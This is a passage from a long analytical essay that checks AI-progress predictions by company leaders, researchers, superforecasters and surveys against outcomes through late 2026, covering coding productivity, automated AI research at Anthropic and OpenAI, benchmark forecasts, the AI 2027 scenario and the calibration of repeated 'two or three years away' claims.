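Even if Amodei's prediction had come true on time, it would have been hard to tell how much faster anyone was working. Patel pointed out to him that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all the lines in one sense. AI also makes it easy to produce code of little value, which raises the share it writes without adding much useful output. Greenblatt guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of the code. This surprised a reader of the post, who would have expected at least a fourfold gain because developers at good companies remain responsible for the quality of whatever they merge.

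The evidence from that time favors Greenblatt. Anthropic employees said in autumn 2025 that Claude was speeding them up by 20–40%, at a time when AI was probably writing most of the code they committed.

By June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, asked what this implies about the researchers' productivity. Part of the reasoning is that faster coding can raise output only so far if the rest of the work takes as long as before. If an engineer spends half the week coding and half on other work, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then even instantaneous coding would only double the engineer's code output. So either Anthropic's engineers now write much more code for each useful result,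 perhaps because testing an idea takes less effort, or AI has sped up the rest of their work too. The eightfold figure can't show how much of each has happened.

### Agents in the workforce

In his January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies." An agent is an AI system that uses software tools on its own to carry out a task in many steps. The prediction had a clear deadline, but Altman said only that it "may" come true, and he gave no measure of output.

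The first half came true, at least in programming. Companies bought coding agents in large numbers, and Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown from about $1 billion to $9–10 billion in 2025. That growth shows customers wanted AI, but they could have paid for it without producing much more.

The second half has less support. METR ran an experiment in which experienced developers did some tasks with AI and others without. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when developers used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), even though the developers felt more productive. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) said that newer tools were probably speeding developers up, but it could not tell by how much, because it had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and because it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

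Amodei objected when Patel brought up the original experiment. He said that the benefit was "really unambiguous" at Anthropic, where commercial pressure left no time for tools that only felt useful. But he put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20% in February 2026, and at about 5% six months earlier, which he said "doesn't register". By his estimate, then, agents had barely changed the output of a leading AI company by the middle of 2025, and they probably hadn't changed other companies' output much more. Since Altman wrote "may", his prediction wasn't strictly false, but anyone who planned for a visible change that year would have been disappointed.

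### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's next prediction was more specific. In a livestream in October 2025, Altman said the company thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He called these goals the "core thrust of our research program", according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026), reprinted from Engadget. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company planned around such dates internally but might be quite wrong about them.

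On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. At a developer conference later that month, Altman said, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026).

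This is the best result among the leaders' checkable predictions, but OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured it, citing "our measurements" in the announcement. The definition doesn't include a success rate, so it could fit a system that completes three-day tasks nine times out of ten or a far less useful one that completes them one time in three. "Plausible" is also a weak claim. If Altman meant something like a 40% chance, he deserves only modest credit for the success and would have deserved little blame for a failure.

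OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments. It warned that overall progress would probably not speed up as much, because AI research has many other bottlenecks.

### What powerful AI by early 2027 would require

In a longer analysis published by Redwood Research in late 2025, Greenblatt looked for ways to test Anthropic's 2027 prediction early. This was difficult partly because Anthropic's wording varied. In a blog post about its advice to the White House, the company wrote that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. The advice itself said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but it also stated that powerful AI would be built during the current administration. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027.

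To make the prediction testable, Greenblatt took "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do three kinds of work with almost no human help: AI research and development, most other scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. If AI systems obviously can't do any of these by July 2027, Greenblatt will count the prediction as false.

Anthropic had published almost no predictions for 2026, so Greenblatt worked out a schedule from the *AI 2027* scenario. In that scenario, AI reaches this level in September 2027, six months later than the date Greenblatt chose to represent Anthropic's forecast. Real AI in October 2025 also seemed about four months behind the scenario, roughly where the scenario had placed it in June 2025. The scenario allows 27 months for the remaining progress, and Anthropic's date allowed only 17:

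17 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.63

Greenblatt therefore compressed the scenario to about 60% of its length. The result assumes fairly smooth progress. A sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could still produce powerful AI after a quiet 2026, but Anthropic did not seem to be forecasting that.

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | An hour and a half of human work |
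| March 2026 | 1.8 times | A day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully or almost fully automated | All or nearly all |
| February 2027 | AI research and development fully or almost fully automated | All or nearly all |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | All or nearly all |

Research engineers build and run the software behind AI experiments. A fivefold speed-up means AI helps the company as much as if all its research engineers thought, typed and talked five times faster. It does not mean five times as much code, nor does it mean AI research as a whole goes five times faster, since experiments also need computing power.

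Greenblatt gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true, mainly because it required progress far above existing trends. If METR's trend in task length continued to the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing 16-hour tasks and an 80% chance of completing three-hour ones. These benchmark tasks are easy to check, and Greenblatt expected AI to do worse on ordinary work inside a company. Greenblatt's median forecast for December 2026 was a speed-up of 1.75 times, slightly less than the schedule required in March.

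Greenblatt took one opposing argument more seriously than the rest. The argument was that in the eighteen months to late 2025, AI had gone from hardly being able to program on its own to being fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate engineering. METR's trend covered too short a period to rule this out. Partly for this reason, Greenblatt gave about a 15% chance that AI would be speeding up engineers more than tenfold by the end of 2026.

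### The milestones against the evidence of 2026

Anthropic's progress was close to the schedule in the spring. In April 2026 the company reported that its staff estimated they were about four times as productive with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Greenblatt doubted the figure in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, because Anthropic had not explained what the employees were estimating. They might have meant that their current tasks would take four times as long without AI. But those tasks could include many that nobody would bother to do without AI, so the company's productivity gain could be much smaller.

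Greenblatt's own guess, with low confidence, was 1.75 times for research engineering and 1.55 times for all technical work. The first figure nearly matches the March milestone of 1.8. Greenblatt, the critic, had not expected that figure until December, so by this estimate progress was about eight months ahead of Greenblatt's forecast.

Surveys like Anthropic's are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the company's use of an earlier staff survey and judged that the results provided little information about risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In its own survey in May, METR (2026) found that respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to twofold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they remembered the experiment in which developers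 felt faster but worked more slowly.

METR researchers then spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

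The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining many benchmarks grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. This lower figure might mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, particularly on the 80%.

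METR measured the progress of the models, while Greenblatt's milestones concern the speed of the engineers. To compare them, one needs a formula for how faster work turns into better AI. Greenblatt had suggested one in the April post. If technical staff work L times faster and have the same computing power for experiments, then

speed of AI progress = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

The exponent is below one because researchers with more ideas still have to share the same chips to test them. The final third stands for progress from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. For progress to be twice as fast, L would have to be about 5.3. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration that METR found, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast, and L is about 4.2. If we start from the lower figure of 1.4 instead, L is only about 2.

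Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, made a similar calculation and got a higher answer. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would take a four- to ninefold speed-up of researchers, and that keeping up that pace would take more, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Cotra's final estimate was roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

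The September milestone of five falls within this wide range. On speed alone, then, the schedule that Greenblatt considered very unlikely may have been nearly on track in the autumn. That is a much better result for Anthropic than its critics expected, but the comparison is rough. METR averaged benchmark progress over about a year, whereas the milestone is for a single month. The milestone also covers only engineers, who probably gain more from AI than other researchers do. And METR's comparison period includes months when AI was already helping a little, while Greenblatt compares with no AI assistance.

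The evidence on how much AI can do alone is less favorable to Anthropic's date. The schedule required the length of engineering tasks that AI usually completes to double about every two months until March 2026, and then about every month until June. In its June paper, according to 智东西, Anthropic cited outside tests in which task length doubled about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow from an hour and a half in October 2025 to about ten hours by September 2026, when the milestone was many months. The outside tests use different tasks from those inside a company, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller or larger, but this difference can hardly account for all of it. OpenAI's research intern, which can do some tasks that take a few days, also falls well short of that milestone.

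METR reached a similar conclusion from inside Anthropic. It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers saw "signs of life". The December milestone requires AI to do nearly all research engineering without help. METR's finding also covers research, so it doesn't quite rule out that AI had reached that level in engineering, but if Anthropic were so close to full automation, METR would probably have seen more than early signs.

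Anthropic's own estimate supports the same conclusion. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. Claude's share rose very quickly, but people still led about three-quarters of the work four months before the schedule's date for AI to do all the engineering.

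The 26% measures how much of the work Claude directs, and Greenblatt's schedule has no milestone for that. It can't be reliably converted into a speed-up either. If Claude's share took no human time and people did everything else without help, the staff would get through the same work 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast. This is far below the figures implied by METR's assessment, because people also use Claude heavily in the work they lead. But Claude's share may also take human time, since "led" doesn't mean that Claude worked alone, and that would make the speed-up smaller.

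Leaders don't always exaggerate their progress in public. In its public August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Greenblatt had worried that Anthropic would overstate its progress to make its forecasts look right. Here the company told the public less than its own data suggested, when acknowledging a factor of two could have triggered its safety policy.

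Greenblatt wrote in advance that if progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt's own forecast but slower than Anthropic's schedule, outsiders should expect powerful AI sooner than they had, and Anthropic should probably expect it later. The evidence up to November fits that case, since engineers' speed has been closer to Anthropic's schedule and AI's independence closer to Greenblatt's forecast. The prediction still has several months to run. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year.

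## Did researchers and professional forecasters do better?

Researchers and professional forecasters mostly did worse than company leaders. On questions that have resolved since 2022, AI researchers and superforecasters usually underestimated progress, and in mathematics the researchers were wrong by decades. Respondents to an online survey about 2025, who were more junior and more bullish, predicted most benchmark scores fairly well but greatly underestimated revenue. Todd's conclusion that company leaders were slightly too optimistic seems right for their short-term predictions, but leaders and researchers rarely answered the same questions.

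AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers several times since 2016, and released the results of its December 2024 survey in September 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about threats to humanity and related technologies. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues introduced the institute's standing panel, LEAP, in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran the online survey, which 421 people answered. The table compares these groups' forecasts with what happened.

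| Question | Who and when | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem? | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| When will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad? | Tournament experts, 2022 | 2030 | July 2025 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2030 | LEAP experts, 2025 | 33% | Reached by the end of 2025 |
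| Longest METR time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, superforecasters and public, April–May 2026 | 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents, about the start of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | Same | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | Same | 88% | 80.9% |
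| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | Same | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | Same | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Same | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

### Mathematics came decades early

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In December 2024, researchers surveyed by AI Impacts thought AI had a 50% chance of solving a problem of that kind by about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the one about the equations that describe how fluids move. By October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

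If the chance is the same every year, the researchers' median of 2054, a 50% chance over 29 years, implies only about a 4% chance by September 2026. The median is also uncertain, because AI Impacts makes judgment calls when it fits curves to the answers and combines them. But even moving the median 17 years earlier, the gap between its two question formats in 2023, would only bring it forward to 2037.

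LEAP (2025) asked an easier version of the question in August and September 2025, requiring only that AI "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize Problem. The 277 experts gave this a 60% chance by 2040, or about 6% in the first year if the yearly chance is constant. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel on other questions, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major problem by the end of 2027.

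Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected such progress. He predicted it in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but one correct forecast, picked out afterwards, is weak evidence that technology executives predict well in general.

AI researchers haven't always been too cautious. In 2016, 352 of them predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that, overall, they had got the pace "just right." By then AI could write high-school essays but couldn't fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds. A good overall result can hide errors in both directions, and the researchers may have been luckier with the mix of tasks in 2016.

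### Experts against superforecasters

The 2022 tournament allows a direct comparison between AI experts and skilled forecasters. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong...*, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group had given to four results in AI.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
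| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, experts would have given the whole set about 65 times as much probability as superforecasters did. That overstates the experts' lead, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores, which makes the results more like one or two surprises than four. The experts were surprised too. According to Gizmodo, they had expected the Olympiad gold in 2030, about five years later than it came.

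Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, partly because superforecasters expected less from new technology in both AI and climate. This made them less accurate about AI but more accurate about carbon capture. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed higher than either group expected.

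Their training may encourage this caution. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, LEAP's 60 superforecasters earned the title in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. On many geopolitical questions, a forecaster can do well by assuming that little will change. The typical participant in the 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, and about slow-moving quantities. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

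By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group. The median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. The panel had also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average rating rose by 0.39 points among superforecasters and by 0.20 among experts. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated AI the most, but these results show that they had already begun to revise those forecasts.

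### Forecasts that fell behind the trend

LEAP's experts underestimated AI progress in 2025, much as the tournament's experts had in 2022. The median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Todd gives a best score of 53% for the end of 2025. The two figures may differ because the benchmark's problems change over time, but by either figure, AI reached the score forecast for 2030 about five years early.

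The pattern was similar on FrontierMath. Todd's forecast of 32% by the end of 2026 was higher than most of the panel's, but the best score had already reached 40% a year before then. The later score of 94% is not strictly comparable because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Errors in the answer key limit the score a model can get. But the 40% came before the revision, so most of the panel's forecasts were too low on the original test as well.

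The time-horizon question shows what the panel was assuming. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest measured horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The experts' median for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, a little over one doubling in about eight and a half months, or one doubling every seven months. METR's recent data suggested faster growth. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. At four months per doubling, the forecast would have been:

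1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 4) ≈ 6.4 hours

Todd predicted about six. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel's starting point was out of date because Anthropic had built a much better model that METR had not yet added to its chart.

Todd gives two reasons for making similar errors in early 2025. Progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often forecast a rate between the new trend and the old, slower one, in case the faster growth did not last. Todd also underestimated how quickly low benchmark scores can rise. If a score tends to double in a given time, it rises from 10% to 20% as quickly as it rose from 2% to 4%, so a forecast of 12% would be much too low.

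The people who answered AI Digest's survey were better at forecasting benchmark scores, although few were senior researchers. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI found that about three-quarters reported some experience in AI, and that 80% of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, but that belief probably didn't help their forecasts, because respondents who gave later dates did about as well. More likely, they did well because they followed benchmarks closely and the survey gave them recent scores to start from.

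Even this group misjudged particular benchmarks. Its forecast for Cybench was too low, partly because some respondents thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores, which might suggest that their models were good at hacking. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and some respondents had expected companies to tune their models to a test whose results they often advertised.

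Forecasting well one year also doesn't guarantee doing so the next. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421 and made new predictions in January 2026. By early March, she had written in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her new forecasts for software engineering already seemed "much too conservative."

### Revenue, risk and public opinion

Forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects outside benchmarks, but they weren't always too low. Their biggest miss for 2025 was underestimating revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the correct figure at the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion, so the old data explain only a small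 part of the error.

Revenue beat forecasts again in 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. But Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out to be too high.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these answers is

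(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone by, but the mistake about weapons is informative. Many respondents correctly thought that AI would struggle to invent new threats. But a model could also reach the higher rating by helping people with basic training create a threat of this kind, and respondents underestimated how well models would do that.

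Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure was about 0.6%. Todd adds that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and so far they have been right. They did underestimate what AI could do and how much customers would pay for it.

### Ranges that were too narrow

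A forecaster can get the median wrong without being overconfident, as long as the range around it is wide enough. Late in 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers of a personal website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For many of the questions, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer.

One question was about how AI would rank against human participants in a programming contest. Carlini (2025) found that no possible answer fell inside more than half of the readers' ranges, so at least half the readers will be wrong whatever happens. Anyone could have avoided being wrong by answering "0% to 100%", but people chose narrow ranges on this and the other questions.

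Carlini saw this overconfidence both in people who expected AGI soon and in people who thought language models would never be useful. On training costs, though, readers who thought a model could cost tens of billions of dollars to train tended to give wide ranges, while others were very confident that no training run would cost more than a billion. These readers were not a random sample of researchers or investors, so companies may plan with wider ranges. Still, the result is a reason to distrust any narrow range for AGI, whether two to three years or thirty to forty.

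### A scenario that was slightly too fast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, erred in the opposite direction from most forecasts. In its scenario, AI takes over all programming at a leading company in 2027 and develops into superintelligence later that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped create *AI 2027*, compared its numerical predictions with what had happened. A grade of 100% meant progress had kept pace with the scenario, and 50% meant it had been half as fast.

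In February 2026, they graded overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the events it set in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose more slowly than forecast. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

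The grade depends a lot on the method. The 65% comes from averaging within categories first, while a simple average of all the predictions gives 75%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the simple average was the worse measure, although it made their forecast look more accurate. Time horizons were harder to grade because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress was 4% faster than their model's central path but a third slower than the path on the graph, which was the only one readers could see in 2025.

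By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Some of the rise reflects faster progress in 2026, but the group also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, such as the one for SWE-bench Verified. Without a grade based on the same predictions throughout, it's hard to tell how much progress sped up relative to the scenario. The group also acknowledged that it was clearly wrong to predict that China would merge its AI projects and prioritize acquiring chips in mid-2026.

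In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. In February, they had thought progress on this measure was behind the scenario. Their calculation relies on METR's uncertain estimate for one company, so it doesn't show that events overall are ahead of the scenario. *AI 2027* has been closer on revenue and the general pace of progress than most expert forecasts, but its main prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, can't be judged yet.

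### How do company leaders compare?

Todd suggests that when company leaders said something would happen in six months, people should have expected it in six to eighteen. This correction fits the two clearest cases. Amodei's prediction about code took between 14 and 18 months to come true instead of three to six, and OpenAI's research intern arrived on time. The correction is useful because it gives people a reason not to dismiss leaders' near-term claims as hype. Someone who had ignored those claims and relied on LEAP's median expert would have been badly unprepared for the AI of 2026.

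It is harder to conclude that leaders are better forecasters. LEAP's panelists had to answer questions that someone else had chosen, each with a number and a deadline. Leaders chose what to predict and how to word it, and could skip anything they found uncertain. The comparison also depends on which leaders and predictions one counts. Leaders look less accurate if one includes Musk's forecasts of AI smarter than any person. The rule for six-month predictions also can't be used to judge a five-year forecast. A fair test would ask leaders and panelists the same questions at the same time.

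The timing of Todd's comparison also makes forecasters look more cautious than they may turn out to be. In October 2026, a forecast for the end of the year could already be shown to be too low if AI had passed it, but not too high, because AI still had two months to reach it. The imbalance is greater for forecasts about 2030. AI Digest's survey avoids this problem because all its benchmark questions were about the end of 2025, which had already passed. Its median forecast was close on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. This is a much milder underestimate than Todd's examples suggest, although the survey's respondents were unusually bullish.

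The misses are also correlated. Scores on mathematics and programming rose together after 2024, and better models brought in more revenue. Forecasters who expected this acceleration would have looked more accurate on most questions than those who expected the old trend to continue. If progress slowed in 2027, that ranking could reverse, as the ranking of superforecasters and experts did between questions about AI and questions about carbon capture.

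Benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to AGI. METR designed RE-Bench to track the automation of AI research, and AI had outscored human experts on it by the end of 2025. Yet METR's assessment of Anthropic almost a year later showed that AI still needed people for the most important parts of model training. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Revenue is better evidence that AI is useful, but a company can earn a lot from systems that still need people to direct them.

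The 2022 tournament gives another reason not to infer too much from short-term success. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. Superforecasters in the tournament also gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. If he does, the company leaders will have been much closer than either group, but otherwise the superforecasters will have been closest, despite their poor record on benchmarks.

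The fast progress of 2025 and 2026 has brought some opposing forecasters closer together. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has long argued for later dates. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Both thought even 20% was high enough to require serious planning. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is still 2040.

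## Can "two or three years away" be calibrated if it is said every year?

A forecast of "two or three years away" can be calibrated even if it is repeated every year, at least for a while. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, the typical wait stays the same, and an honest forecaster will keep giving the same answer until AGI arrives. But each year without AGI is also evidence that the yearly chance is lower than the forecaster thought, and this evidence builds up fastest against those who predict the shortest waits. The records of Amodei, Hassabis and Musk are too short and too vaguely worded to prove that any of them is badly calibrated, though Musk's looks the worst.

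### The complaint that AGI is always twenty years away

Critics have long complained that forecasters keep placing AGI the same number of years away. The best-known evidence comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), a study of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers had collected the predictions for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

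About a third of the predictions labelled as coming from experts (21 of 62) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. One popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too distant to be proved wrong during the forecaster's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

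Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, later noticed that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column for experts. They had apparently misread a column about whether a prediction relied on expert authority. As a result, they counted the futurist Ray Kurzweil and several others as both experts and non-experts. Their finding that the two groups made similar predictions was therefore unfounded. The clustering of dates held up better. When Armstrong regrouped the predictions, 54% of those by AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else.

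The people in the database also weren't typical of the field. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version, with 65 predictions instead of 95, in which public statements gave dates roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of the predictions in a collection of individual forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists, or people interviewed by one man in 2011 and 2012. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50. "Always twenty years away" describes the people who liked to make public predictions better than it describes researchers in general.

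Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed had mostly put AI about as many years away as the other predictions did, and inferred that newer predictions probably had the same flaws. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that selection bias undermines this inference. By 2012, a prediction made in 1990 could only have failed if it gave AI less than 22 years to arrive, so the failed predictions are mostly short ones, however good the rest are. A direct comparison does show that people predicted similar waits before and after 2000. This could mean that they ignored what had happened in the meantime, but AI Impacts notes that some reasonable forecasts also keep predicting the same wait as time passes.

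### Why the wait can stay the same

The hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the hazard rate for AGI is always 25%. This is like drawing one card a year from a full deck and waiting for a heart. The chance of still having no AGI after *t* years is 0.75^t, which reaches one half when

t = ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.75 ≈ 2.4 years

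A forecaster who knows the hazard rate will therefore say "two or three years". There is a 42% chance (0.75³) that AGI won't arrive in the next three years, and if it doesn't, the forecaster will correctly say "two or three years" again. There is a 10% chance that it won't arrive in the next eight years. When AGI does arrive, all but the last two or three of these annual forecasts will look wrong, so the number of misses mainly reflects how long AGI took to arrive.

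The table compares this with two other hazard rates, also chosen for illustration.

| Chance of AGI each year | Median wait | Chance of no AGI in 3 years | Chance of no AGI in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 86% | 66% |
| 25% | 2.4 years | 42% | 10% |
| 50% | 1 year | 13% | 0.4% |

Three years without AGI are about twice as likely if the yearly chance of AGI is 5% as if it is 25% (86% versus 42%). After those three years, someone who first trusted two forecasters equally should favor the one who said 5% by about two to one, and after eight years without AGI by nearly seven to one. Two to one is fairly weak evidence, so a person who began 80% sure that the 25% forecaster was right should still be about 66% sure after three years.

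The forecaster should also learn from each year that passes without AGI. Repeating "2.4 years" indefinitely makes sense only if the forecaster is certain of the hazard rate, and nobody is certain of it for AGI. Someone who thinks annual hazard rates of 5% and 25% are equally likely should start with a median wait of about five years. After three years without AGI, and with no other news, the median remaining wait should grow to about seven years.

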